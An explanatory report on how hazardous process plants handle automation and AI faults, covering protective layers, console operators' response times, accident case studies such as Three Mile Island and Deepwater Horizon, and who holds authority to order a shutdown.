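# Responding to an AI or Automation Failure at a Hazardous Site: Shutdown Authority, Evacuation and the Console Operator

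## What stands between an automation fault and a catastrophe?

Chemical plants, refineries, nuclear reactors and offshore platforms run mostly under automatic control. Instruments measure temperature, pressure, level and flow, and computers compare the readings with targets and adjust valves and pumps. A small crew watches from a control room. An automation fault occurs when a control, alarm or protective system fails to act, acts wrongly, or gives false information about the process. Often another device or a person catches the fault before it does harm. If neither does, people on site may have only minutes to decide whether to stop the process and whether to evacuate anyone.

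In an imaginary plant, a steel vessel holds several tonnes of reacting liquid. The reaction is exothermic (it gives off heat), so cooling water runs through a jacket around the vessel while a stirrer keeps the contents mixed. If the water stops, the reaction heats the mixture.

Once a reaction produces heat faster than the vessel can shed it, the temperature rises at an accelerating pace. The European Commission (2016) explained why in an accident bulletin: heat loss rises linearly with temperature, while heat production rises exponentially. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, a leaflet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives the rule of thumb that heat production doubles with every 10 °C. Suppose the reactor is in balance at 80 °C with cooling water at 20 °C. Heat leaves in proportion to the 60-degree difference. If the mixture warms to 90 °C, the outflow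 grows by a sixth and production doubles; at 100 °C the outflow has grown by a third and production has quadrupled. Unless something adds cooling, the temperature climbs until the reactants run out or the vessel bursts. Engineers call this thermal runaway, and the pressure it creates is usually what destroys the equipment.

A fault can become a catastrophe within minutes. In 2007, a reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories, a small chemical manufacturer in Florida, ten minutes after the operator reported a cooling problem. This account comes from *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

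### The protective layers

The control system is the layer closest to the process. It consists of automatic loops that hold temperature, pressure, level and flow at their targets, or setpoints, in normal running. In the example, a sensor reads the temperature and a controller opens the cooling valve wider whenever the reading rises above 80 °C. This loop can correct small disturbances but not a blocked water pipe. An abnormal situation is a departure from normal running that the control system cannot correct and that has not yet caused an automatic shutdown. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) lists worn equipment, faulty sensors and disturbances outside the design among the causes.

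An alarm might sound at 90 °C. The console operator, who watches and controls the process from the control room or a remote workstation, must then work out what is wrong and respond, for example by opening a bypass around the stuck valve, starting a standby pump or sending a colleague out to look. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* contrasts this layer, which depends on a person, with a relief valve, which does not. Material from Purdue University sets conditions that must hold before a designer may count on the operator: a real alarm and not merely a number on a screen, someone always present to hear it, training and a procedure for the response, and about 20 minutes before the hazard arrives. T2's operator had ten minutes left when he called for help. At a caramel-coloring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, about 18 minutes passed between the closing of a vent valve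 and the explosion of the reactor, according to CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026). By Purdue's criteria, a designer should not have relied on the operator in either case. Responding is even harder during an alarm flood, when more alarms arrive than one operator can read and act on, a threshold commonly set at over ten in ten minutes.

The next layer acts without an operator. A safety instrumented system uses separate sensors, logic and valves to bring the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. In the example, it might act at 100 °C, closing the feed, cutting the heating and opening an emergency water supply. This automatic shutdown is called a trip. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous activities, describes the common fail-safe arrangement, in which losing power or signal drives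 the process toward the safe state. The system may still depend on outside utilities. HSE's *Control systems* treats everything a safety function requires, including utilities, as part of the safety system, so if the emergency water needs an electric pump, the pump's power supply is part of that system too.

If the pressure keeps climbing, a relief valve opens or a rupture disc, a thin metal plate, bursts and lets the contents out. Containment, such as a catch tank, a walled basin or a scrubber that washes the gas, then limits where they go. HSE guidance also lists measures that act on the reaction itself, such as quenching it with cold liquid or adding an inhibitor, a chemical that slows it. Relief devices work without a signal or a decision, but designers must size them for the right event. The Louisville reactor's relief system worked as built, but it would have had to be four times larger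 to save the vessel. CSB concluded that at T2 a relief device of any size set to open at the plant's 400 pounds per square inch would probably have failed once a second, hotter reaction had begun. The existing disc would likely have vented the first reaction in time if it had been set at 75. Management at both companies had not understood what the chemicals could do, and no layer reliably protects against a hazard its designers have not recognized.

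Emergency response is the last safeguard, and it can only reduce the number of people near the reactor, not save the reactor itself. On site, it includes the muster, in which everyone gathers at set points to be counted before they leave or shelter. Off site, it may include a protective action, which is an instruction to the public to evacuate, stay indoors or take another measure against a release.

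Stacking independent layers of protection lowers risk because their probabilities of failure multiply. Engineers rate a rarely used safety system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. In an invented example, cooling fails once in ten years, the operator misses one such alarm in ten, and the safety instrumented system and the relief valve each fail one time in a hundred. The vessel bursts once in a million years if these failures are independent, but once in a hundred years if a single cause disables both the safety instrumented system and the relief valve.

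A single cause has disabled several layers of protection at real plants. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2019) described a plant where the pressure control was in manual, the high-pressure interlock (a device that blocks a dangerous condition) was bypassed, and staff had disabled the relief valves because they leaked. The resulting explosion injured 29 people. The site habitually switched off safeguards to keep production going, so layers that looked separate on the drawings shared a weakness. Purdue University tells designers to count the operator as a layer only once, and to count the control system only if it is independent of the initiating fault, so a cooling loop doesn't count as protection against the failure of its own valve.

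### Three kinds of automation fault

In the simplest kind of fault, a needed action does not happen. For example, a reactor warms and the controller calls for more cooling water, but the valve stays shut. At Louisville, the controller was commanding the vent valve to open fully, but the valve remained closed, and the CSB could not establish why. An alarm or a safety instrumented system can fail in the same way, and the fault may stay hidden for months because the device does not have to act until there is an emergency.

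A wrong action is a movement that the process did not need. For example, the controller may close the water valve on a hot reactor, turn on the heating, or open the jacket's drain valve and empty the jacket. The equipment responds promptly, which can make the fault hard to spot, because a valve moving on a wrong command looks much like one working correctly. A trip without cause is also a wrong action. It takes the plant toward a safe state, but it puts the crew through a shutdown and a restart, and Alhazmi notes that process-safety incidents concentrate in those transitions.

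With a false picture, the measurements or the display no longer match the vessel. Suppose the temperature sensor sticks at 78 °C while the mixture rises past 95 °C. The controller, working as designed, reduces the cooling. No alarm sounds, and the console operator sees a reactor running slightly cold. The controller, the alarm and the operator all depend on the same bad reading, which is why the safety instrumented system should have its own sensors. CSB listed faulty temperature indication among the single failures that could have left the T2 reactor short of cooling, along with a supply valve failing closed and a drain valve failing open. It never determined which had occurred.

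Separate sensors are not enough if someone tampers with the logic that processes their readings. Perez recounts that in 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, that was built to reprogram the safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

### Stopping a process plant

A reactor's energy is in the liquid, so cutting the power doesn't remove the danger as it does on a conveyor belt. Stopping the feed helps, but cutting all power would also stop the stirrer and the water pump, which need to keep running. The European Commission bulletin describes what happens next. The unreacted material keeps reacting, and the temperature rises in proportion to how much of it there is. At the higher temperature, a second reaction may start, in which the product or the solvent breaks down and gives off more heat. Without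 stirring, the liquid can also develop hot spots where a runaway begins.

An emergency shutdown is a rapid stop of the process in a fixed order, started by a person or a trip. For the example reactor, the order might be to close the feed and cut the heating, keep the stirrer and pump running, and open the cooling fully. If the temperature still rises, the next steps are to add inhibitor or cold liquid, and then to vent. Under T2's earlier written procedures, operators had to fully open the water supply valve and a manual bypass if cooling failed. The procedures in use on the day of the explosion contained no instructions for a cooling failure.

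The sequence ends in a safe state, the condition in which the process can be left without causing harm. Some equipment may have to keep running to maintain that state. Our reactor may need hours of cooling water before its contents are spent, so the site needs backup power for the pump. Nuclear plants are the best-known case, because radioactive material in the core keeps producing decay heat after the chain reaction stops. In the designs that Hanauer surveyed in *The Human Factor in Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (1982), automatic devices shut down the chain reaction, began the cooling and closed the barriers against a release, while operators were responsible for the later removal of decay heat. HSE warns that even a powder dryer can become dangerous after shutdown, because its insulation holds the heat in and leftover powder may start to decompose.

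Rule-makers have long distinguished an immediate stop from an orderly one. Perez points out that machinery standards separate cutting power at once from bringing a machine to a controlled stop and then removing power. When an American court halts work because of imminent danger, the statute allows operations to be stopped "in a safe and orderly manner".

### The people and what they decide

The console operator makes the first and most frequent decisions, such as which alarm to answer, which setpoint to change, and whether to start standby equipment. Many sites also let the operator start an emergency shutdown, and US federal rules assign that task to "qualified operators". Outside operators work among the equipment and can see or hear what the screens don't show. Apart from these duties, a worker may have stop-work authority, the right to halt a task or process without prior approval if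 they believe it is dangerous.

A shift supervisor runs the crew, sends people to where the trouble is, and normally decides when to depart from the day's plan or call for help. Engineers know why the limits are set where they are. They advise on what a strange reading means and how long the equipment will hold, often by telephone at night. The site manager is responsible for the whole site, including its production and its dealings with the company and the authorities. At a small firm, one person may do several of these jobs. At T2, which had 12 employees, the engineer who came to help in the control room was one of the two owners.

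Once an abnormal situation becomes an emergency, one person at a time, the incident commander, is in charge of the response. A shift supervisor may fill this role for the first few minutes, until a fire officer arrives and takes over. A public authority normally decides on protective actions for the public, though a fire service's incident commander may order one directly. After the explosion at T2, the incident commander ordered an evacuation of the area within half a mile. In Louisville, local officials told everyone within a mile to stay indoors, an order that lasted about an hour and a half.

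### Where an AI system can sit

An AI system can enter this arrangement in three positions, which differ in what it may control. As an adviser, it reads the measurements and offers a diagnosis or a suggestion, and the console operator decides what to do. Alhazmi places much existing work on language models and plant faults in this category, as diagnosis without authority to act. An adviser can't move a valve, but it can mislead the operator. If it attributes the rising temperature to a bad sensor when the pump is failing, the operator may lose time needed to respond.

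An AI supervisory layer sits above the control system and proposes or makes changes to the process. In Alhazmi's design, tested on a simulated plant, a language model may change setpoints within fixed limits, switch on protective functions that engineers have prepared, run approved procedures, do nothing, or start an orderly shutdown. It has no command for moving a valve directly. A conventional program checks each proposal against the operating limits and tests the riskier ones in a simulation before they take effect. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, built a simulated plant with eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions. Their AI agents also sit above the control system and have no permission to bypass the protective logic.

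The characteristic danger in this position is that working equipment carries out a wrong action. If the AI raises the reactor's target from 80 to 88 °C, the control loop will hold the reactor at 88 °C, closer to the point where the reaction produces heat faster than cooling can remove it. Vyas and Mercangöz warn that an agent may identify a fault correctly and still recommend a step that hastens a trip.

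An AI acting as a direct controller replaces the control loop and moves the cooling valve itself. Learned controllers already control equipment directly in some settings, such as shaping hot plasma in experimental fusion machines. Language models are much further from being able to do this. Alhazmi describes the attempts so far as small feasibility demonstrations, with no guarantee that the loop will stay stable, that an answer will come in time, or that the process will stay within its limits. On the example reactor, a late answer is enough to do harm because the valve stays where it was while the temperature climbs, and the next protection is an alarm or a trip.

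## What can the person at the console do in the first minutes?

A console operator has to notice an automation fault, diagnose it, choose a response, carry it out and check that it worked. *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed* (Lackman and Söderlund, 2013), a study for Sweden's nuclear regulator, similarly divides any control task into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Checking the result matters in a process plant because a valve may not move as commanded, and even when it does, several tonnes of hot liquid respond slowly.

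### Five steps and the time they take

An operator notices a failure within seconds if a single alarm sounds in a quiet control room. It takes longer if the alarm is one line in a scrolling list, and the operator may never notice if the faulty instrument is the one that should raise the alarm.

Diagnosis is usually the slowest step and the hardest to predict. *The Human Factor in Nuclear Power Plant Safety* explains the variation with a model by the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who distinguished three levels of behavior. At the skill level, people respond to a familiar signal almost without thinking. At the rule level, they recognize a situation and apply a procedure they remember or look up. At the knowledge level, no rule fits, and they have to reason from what they know about how the plant works. An operator who has often seen the cooling pump stop can start the standby pump at once. If the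 reactor warms while the screen shows the pump running and the valve open, the cause could be a blocked pipe, a bad sensor or the wrong material in the feed, and the operator needs different evidence to confirm each one.

In a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann estimated how often a control room crew would fail to diagnose an abnormal event in the time available. They assumed that no crew could do it within one minute. They put the chance of failure at about one in ten after ten minutes, one in a hundred after 20, and one in a thousand after 30. These figures rest largely on expert judgment, so the general trend is more reliable than any single value.

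Choosing a response is quick if one procedure clearly applies. Acting takes seconds from the console but many minutes if a colleague must walk to a valve and turn it by hand. Checking whether the action worked takes as long as the process needs to respond.

Suppose the example reactor's alarm sounds at 90 °C. The operator needs one minute to notice and read it, six to work out that the water valve has stuck, and one to decide to open the bypass. An outside operator takes five minutes to reach the bypass and open it, and the temperature takes four more to start falling. These invented figures add up to 17 minutes, which leaves three of the 20 in Purdue University's criteria. That is too little time for another six-minute diagnosis if the first is wrong.

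### The limits that designers set

Many plants follow the alarm guide published by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. The association considers an average of one alarm every ten minutes acceptable in steady running. In the first ten minutes after an upset, it considers a rate up to the flood threshold manageable, though difficult if several alarms need a complex response. If more than 100 alarms arrive in those ten minutes, it expects the operator to abandon the alarm list. Even ten alarms in ten minutes leave the operator only a minute to read each one, acknowledge it and decide whether it changes the diagnosis.

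Process safety standards also limit how much protection a designer may claim from an operator. Most alarms run through the ordinary control system, and IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, lets a protection layer in that system reduce the calculated risk by a factor of ten at most. An operator who misses one alarm in ten provides exactly that reduction. A well-drilled crew may do better, but the designer can't count the difference. If a hazard calls for a thousandfold reduction, equipment has to provide at least a hundredfold.

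According to Lackman and Söderlund, the International Atomic Energy Agency requires automatic safety systems at nuclear plants to handle foreseen events without human help at first, which gives operators 30 minutes before they have to act. This delay is meant to let them follow what the equipment is doing, rather than jump to a conclusion and intervene wrongly. Purdue's 20 minutes is a weaker safeguard because it does not ensure that anything else will keep the plant safe in the meantime.

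The nuclear rule reflects a distrust of quick decisions that the psychologist James Reason did not share. After studying rescues from dangerous situations, he concluded that people sometimes have no time for analysis and that their rapid intuitive decisions are usually right. But a collection of rescues leaves out most of the occasions when intuition failed. Lackman and Söderlund point out that accident reports have the opposite bias, because incidents that an operator stops early are rarely reported. Neither kind of record shows how often fast human judgment succeeds.

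### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers who regard people as unreliable try to remove them from the system, but automate only what they understand well enough to specify. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not automate, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge thought that people were poorly placed to monitor an automated process or to take over when it failed. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a motivated person cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour without missing things. Taking over requires practice, which the automation has removed, and a current picture of the process, which someone running the plant by hand builds up continuously. Bainbridge noted that process operators used to arrive 15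 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator facing a sudden failure doesn't have that time. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

Later research supports much of this but also finds benefits in automation. Lackman and Söderlund cite work by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, who found that heavy automation erodes skill and awareness of the situation, and that people who trust a system too much may miss its errors. Parasuraman's group also found that collecting information automatically lightens the operator's mental load. In a 2010 experiment, Lin and colleagues assigned 20 engineering students, working in groups, to tasks in a simulated nuclear control room at different levels of automation. More automation reduced the students' workload, but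 they understood the situation best when they took part in the decisions and left much of the execution to machines. With too little automation, they were probably too busy to stop and think. The study was small and used students, but it is evidence against simply giving operators more to do by hand.

At the Swedish nuclear plant that Lackman and Söderlund visited, most safety functions ran automatically and the operator could not intervene. The plant automated everyday functions cautiously so that the crew stayed alert and did not trust the equipment too much. It made an exception for jobs such as starting a turbine, which overload a person with steps and information.

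### False pictures at Three Mile Island and Milford Haven

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor tripped within seconds. A relief valve opened to lower pressure in the cooling system and should have closed about ten seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape. The valve's indicator light in the control room went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had stopped signaling the valve to open. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and that no system suppressed the unimportant ones.

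Emergency pumps started automatically after about two minutes and poured water into the reactor. About two and a half minutes later, the operators cut the flow back sharply. A gauge showed water rising in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates pressure, and they had been trained never to let it fill completely. But water in the cooling system was boiling, and the steam was pushing liquid into the tank. *The Human Factor in Nuclear Power Plant Safety* lists the operators' inference that a full pressurizer meant a full reactor as one of their errors.

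The crew took eight minutes to discover that two closed valves were blocking the backup feedwater. They took more than two hours to recognize that the relief valve was stuck open and close another valve in the same line. The relief valve had already been leaking while the plant was running, which made the signs that it was stuck harder to recognize. Much of the core melted, and two days later the governor advised pregnant women and young children nearby to leave.

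The Kemeny commission concluded that the Three Mile Island accident would have been minor if the crew had left the emergency cooling on. The automatic system had responded correctly within minutes, but the operators misdiagnosed the problem and overrode it. A separate inquiry for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission attributed their errors mainly to conditions outside their control, including poor training and procedures, misleading instruments and the design of the control room. Lackman and Söderlund describe how, after this accident and Chernobyl, the nuclear industry tended to automate more and give operators fewer ways to stop a safety function.

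In July 1994, a lightning storm disturbed several units at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and operators spent about five hours trying to steady the one that cracks heavy oil into lighter products. The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* records that the control system showed operators an open valve when the valve was actually shut. Liquid built up behind it and eventually overfilled a drum in the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

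In its full 1997 investigation report, HSE counted 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes, an average of one every 2.3 seconds, with two operators to deal with them. Even if they had split the alarms equally, each would have faced about 13 times the rate that defines an alarm flood. The screens had no overview of the process. A display comparing the flow into the unit with the flow out might have exposed the shut valve, because liquid was entering a vessel and not leaving it.

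The crew had a better opportunity to act hours before the flood. The failings listed in HSE's summary include attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The crew could have stopped it without identifying the faulty valve, because it was enough to recognize that the unit was still unstable after several hours and nobody could explain why.

### A familiar alarm at La Porte

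In November 2014, staff at DuPont's insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas, were trying to clear a blocked pipe that carried methyl mercaptan, a toxic and flammable chemical. Water had entered the pipe and formed an ice-like solid with the chemical. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019), the plant's technical team had operators run hot water over the pipe. Because methyl mercaptan expands as it warms, the operators also opened valves from the pipe to a waste gas line. They did not realize this gave the liquid a path into the production building.

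The work released small amounts of gas, which set off 32 alarms on the control panel in the 17 hours before the accident. A single operator could easily have handled that rate of about one alarm every half hour. Some staff attributed the alarms to the ongoing work. They had also grown used to the smell, which people can detect at two parts per billion, while the alarms sounded only at 25 parts per million. The plant had no warning lights or sirens in the building for this gas, so workers there depended on someone at the console to tell them about an alarm.

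Early on November 15, the plug melted and liquid flowed into the waste gas line. Safety News Alert reported that high-pressure alarms then appeared on the consoles. The staff had a familiar explanation for the alarms, because liquid often collected in that line and their daily instructions told them to drain it. Two workers went to drain the line. This time, the liquid was methyl mercaptan, and its vapor filled the building. Three operators and a shift supervisor died.

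In Rasmussen's terms, the staff applied a rule that had worked many times to a situation that only looked the same. A lower alarm rate would not have helped them. A standing rule would have protected the workers even without a correct diagnosis if it had required staff to treat every gas alarm as a real release and to keep out anyone without breathing protection until they had ruled that out. At La Porte, staff instead went to look for leaks by smell, without breathing protection.

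### A prepared action at Philadelphia

The operator at Philadelphia Energy Solutions had less than three minutes and did not know what had happened, but still took the most important step, triggering the rapid dump system from the control room. The system drained the unit's hydrofluoric acid into a separate drum. The refinery used this highly toxic acid to make a component of gasoline. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fire and Explosions at Philadelphia Energy Solutions Refinery Hydrofluoric Acid Alkylation Unit* (2022) describes the incident.

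On June 21, 2019, a corroded pipe elbow burst at about 4:00:16 a.m. The first alarms were for vibration in two pumps and low flow in a feed line. Others followed in quick succession, some from acid detectors. The console operator radioed a colleague in the unit and suggested that a pump had lost flow. The colleague replied that the event was bigger than that, but the radio garbled the words. At 4:02:06, the vapor cloud ignited, and the camera feeds in the control room went black.

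A field operator who had just escaped the fire then radioed instructions to dump the acid and shut everything down. The console operator started the dump at 4:02:37, 31 seconds after ignition and two minutes and 21 seconds after the pipe burst. The refinery's target was two and a half minutes. The system drained about 339,000 pounds of acid. At 4:03:21, the operator activated a second interlock, which stopped the acid pumps and closed remotely operated valves.

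The operator next tried to start the pumps for the unit's water cannons, which were there to knock acid vapor out of the air. The operator sent the command from the console at 4:12, but the pumps didn't start. The control connection had failed at the moment of ignition, and a backup power supply had failed nine seconds later. A field operator tried to reach the pumps on foot, but the heat was too great. At about 4:39, a shift supervisor in firefighting gear reached them and started one by hand. The company estimated that about 3,270 pounds of acid escaped into the atmosphere.

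The console operator also could not cut off the fuel, because the large hydrocarbon vessels downstream of the break had no valves that could be closed remotely. Flame from the broken pipe burned against one of the vessels until it exploded at 4:22. A fragment weighing about 38,000 pounds flew across the Schuylkill River. Five workers and a firefighter had minor injuries.

The dump worked because engineers had reduced the operator's task to a single command and management had set a time for it. Even so, the operator had alarms and instruments but acted only after someone who could see the fire told them to, with nine seconds left.

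### Predicting when an operator will fail

A supervisor might step in if there were a way to detect that an operator was losing track of the situation. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested whether a control system's ordinary logs could be used to predict failure. They recruited 92 volunteers, mainly master's students in chemical engineering, and analyzed data from 87. The participants operated a simulated formaldehyde plant during three faults.

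In the easiest fault, the automatic pressure control on a tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly. The hardest was a cooling fault that threatened to overheat the reactor and set off an alarm flood. Participants could not repair it from the console, so they had to keep the reactor stable for 18 minutes, by which time a field operator was supposed to have fixed the cooling.

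The volunteers worked in four groups. The first had unfiltered alarms and paper procedures, and the second had prioritized alarms. The third also had procedures on screen. The fourth had the same tools as the third, plus an AI adviser that detected the fault early, described its likely consequences and listed the steps to recover.

The researchers used a statistical model to predict whether a run would succeed or fail from the number of alarms, how many the participant acknowledged, how many process displays they opened and how quickly they responded. The best version correctly classified 89.5% of the runs and identified 77.8% of the failures. A model that always predicted success would have been right for about 72% of the test runs. The number of alarms was the strongest predictor, followed by the scenario. Reaction time, measured to the participant's first switch from automatic to manual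 control, had no predictive value, so a fast first move did not indicate that the participant had understood the problem.

These results do not yet provide an early warning. The model used totals from the whole run, and a participant's own mistakes can set off more alarms. In the hardest scenario, the "response time" was in effect how long the participant had kept the reactor under control, which is close to the outcome being predicted. A useful tool would have to predict the outcome from the first few minutes of data.

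The results for the alarm flood are more directly relevant to design. The model's estimated chance of success was 98% or 99% for every group in the easiest scenario and between 69% and 91% in the second. In the flood, it was 22% with unfiltered alarms and 52% with prioritized ones, and the two groups' error rates differed significantly. The AI adviser helped participants recover faster from the two simpler faults, but its users had only an estimated 31% chance of success in the flood. Amazu and colleagues also fitted a second model, in which the AI group ranked highest at 45%, so the order of the better-equipped groups is uncertain. None of the four kinds of support made success in the flood likely, though experienced operators would probably do better than students.

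### Dividing the work

A site can leave a prepared shutdown or dump to the console operator if the cue is unmistakable, the command is simple and a false alarm does little harm. Where there are only two or three minutes to act, as at Philadelphia, an automatic trip should back up the operator, because a garbled radio message can use up all of that time. The operator also needs standing permission to act before the cause is known.

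A site's safety should not depend on a person diagnosing an unfamiliar fault within ten minutes, picking out the one alarm that matters among many, or spotting a false reading without a second, independent measurement. Automatic equipment has to keep the plant in a safe state while the crew works on such problems. During that time, the crew should not switch off a protective function because of a single gauge reading. This advice assumes that the protective equipment is working correctly, which may not be true after a deliberate attack.

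With more time, people can take steps that designers did not plan. At the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden in 2006, a short circuit outside the plant knocked out power supplies, and two of the four emergency diesel generators failed to start automatically. The operators lost the signals that showed the position of the control rods, which stop the chain reaction. After 22 minutes, they connected the two generators by hand and could confirm that the reactor was shutting down. The crew had time to investigate because, as Lackman and Söderlund report, even if all four power systems had failed, the core would probably have melted only if nobody had intervened within eight hours.

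At Vandellós in Spain in 1989, a turbine fire melted the pipes that supplied compressed air to the plant's valves, and seawater flooded the reactor building. The reactor shut down automatically, but its cooling was failing, and the temperature came within 5 °C of the point at which cooling could have failed completely. The operators kept the two remaining circulation fans running and adjusted valves by hand, using the handwheel fitted to each air-driven valve. They restored the heat removal system the next day. The water pumps at Philadelphia also had a manual start, but the fire had made the area around it too hot to enter.

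## Who may order the shutdown, and why do people with the authority hesitate?

Depending on the job and the industry, the rules at a hazardous site may allow a person to refuse a task, recommend a shutdown, order one, or break a license condition to protect the public. Usually only a few trained people can order a shutdown, and they may not be the first to see the danger. They sometimes fail to order one even when nobody disputes their authority.

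### Refusing, recommending and ordering

The process safety standard of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which covers sites that handle dangerous chemicals, leaves emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Employers must also write down the conditions that require a shutdown, according to the text of the standard in a DOE (2004) handbook. The Environmental Protection Agency's parallel rule has the same wording, as published in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR, *Operating procedures*). Neither text addresses whether the operator must ask a supervisor first, so each site has to settle that in its own procedures.

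Other employees have a narrower right, which is to refuse dangerous work. *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980) concerned two maintenance workers at an Ohio appliance factory who refused to step onto a wire screen from which a colleague had recently fallen to his death. Their employer sent them home without pay and reprimanded them. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld a federal regulation that protects such a refusal if the worker reasonably fears death or serious injury and reasonably believes that no less drastic alternative exists. According to the appeals court's opinion, available from Justia, there must also be too little time to go through the usual enforcement channels, and the worker must, where possible, have asked the employer to correct the danger.

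The right does not include ordering the employer to fix the hazard. Under this ruling, an outside operator who fears that a reactor is about to burst may walk away from it but cannot make anyone shut it down.

California narrowed this gap after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, which endangered 19 workers and led about 15,000 residents to seek medical attention. A California Department of Industrial Relations rule, in effect since October 2017, lets any refinery employee or contractor's employee recommend a partial or complete shutdown to the operator in charge of a unit. That operator may order one. The grounds for recommending or ordering a shutdown are a "process safety hazard", so nobody has to show that an accident is imminent. The employer must document every shutdown and every recommendation, including those the operator rejects.

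The refiners' lobby, the Western States Petroleum Association, sued over the rule in 2019, and a 2024 settlement committed state regulators to propose amendments. *Refinery and chemical plants* (2026), from the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, describes changes to worker participation that concern advance notice of safety reviews and the choice of employee representatives, not the power to stop work. The steelworkers' union still wanted the stop-work clause written into statute, where regulators could not weaken it. The state senate voted 30 to 9 for a bill to do that in May 2026, but according to CalMatters' *SB 966* (2026), it moved to the inactive file on August 31.

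Nuclear operators have some of the broadest written powers. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, operators at a typical plant should trip the reactor by hand, without asking permission, whenever its safety is in jeopardy. They should also start a safety system that has failed to start itself, and take over a faulty controller if time is short. Every shift has a manager with a senior operator's license, so someone on site can always make the decision.

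Because a reactor still needs cooling after a trip, the crew may have to do something the plant's license forbids, such as using a water source reserved for another purpose. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), permits a reasonable departure from the license or its technical specifications in an emergency, when the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no permitted action that would give adequate protection is immediately apparent. The NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that a licensed senior operator is the lowest rank that can give the approval required by paragraph (y). The plant doesn't need the regulator's consent beforehand, but it must report the departure within an hour. The NRC's newer rules for advanced reactors, published in the eCFR, grant a similar power, and under them a "generally licensed reactor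 operator" may also give the approval.

Government officials can stop a plant too, though usually not within minutes. Perez notes that an OSHA inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the site, because the Secretary of Labor must ask a federal court for an order. The Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, when a lawsuit is impracticable. European law requires governments to ban a site from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

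### Two commanders on the Deepwater Horizon

On the night of April 20, 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing an oil well in about 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico, with 126 people on board. Transocean owned the rig, and BP had hired it. Thrusters held the rig above the well, and a long pipe called a riser connected it to a blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed. The crew could trigger an emergency disconnect from the bridge. Blades in the preventer would cut the drill pipe and seal the well, and the riser would then come loose so the rig could move away.

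Authority on board was split between two people. The offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was connected to a well. The master, or ship's captain, was in charge while it was traveling and was supposed to take command in an emergency. The US Coast Guard's 2011 investigation traced this arrangement to a clerical error by the Marshall Islands, where Transocean had registered the rig. It also found that command did not pass to the master immediately when the emergency began.

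By about 9:40 p.m., oil and gas rising in the well were pushing drilling mud onto the rig. The drilling crew closed a valve in the blowout preventer and sent the flow to an onboard separator, which could not handle it, instead of diverting it overboard. Gas spread across the deck, and gas detectors lit up a panel on the bridge.

The alarm did not sound throughout the rig because the crew had set the general alarm to be activated by hand. The chief electronics technician later testified that managers did not want false alarms waking people at three in the morning. Transocean defended the setting as accepted maritime practice, since a rig has hundreds of local alarms, many with minor causes. But the setting meant that the bridge crew had to interpret a panel full of gas alarms before anyone else got a warning. They sounded the general alarm only after the first explosion, at about 9:49.

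The bridge crew had also left the engines running. Coast Guard investigators thought that an emergency shutdown of the engines at the first gas alarms might have prevented or delayed the explosions. But the engines powered the thrusters, so stopping them would have let the rig drift while still attached to the well.

The supervisor responsible for the blowout preventer ran to the bridge to start the disconnect. He testified that the master told him to calm down and said they were not disconnecting. The chief engineer remembered the master agreeing to disconnect, and someone then calling out that they needed the installation manager's approval. The manager had been in the shower when the explosion happened, and it left debris in his eyes. When the manager reached the bridge, he told them to go ahead. The Coast Guard concluded that the master had asked the manager for permission, although the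 master held command in an emergency. BP's investigators put the attempt to disconnect at about 9:56.

The panel lights showed that the disconnect had started, but no hydraulic fluid flowed, probably because the explosions had already cut the control cables. The seven minutes after the explosion may therefore have made little difference. The crew had a better chance in the eight or nine minutes before it. The presidential commission on the spill judged that diverting the flow overboard or closing the cutting blades at that stage might not have prevented the explosion, but would probably have given the crew more time. Whether closing the blades would have helped is uncertain, because the CSB later concluded that the drill pipe had buckled inside the preventer and kept the blades from sealing the well.

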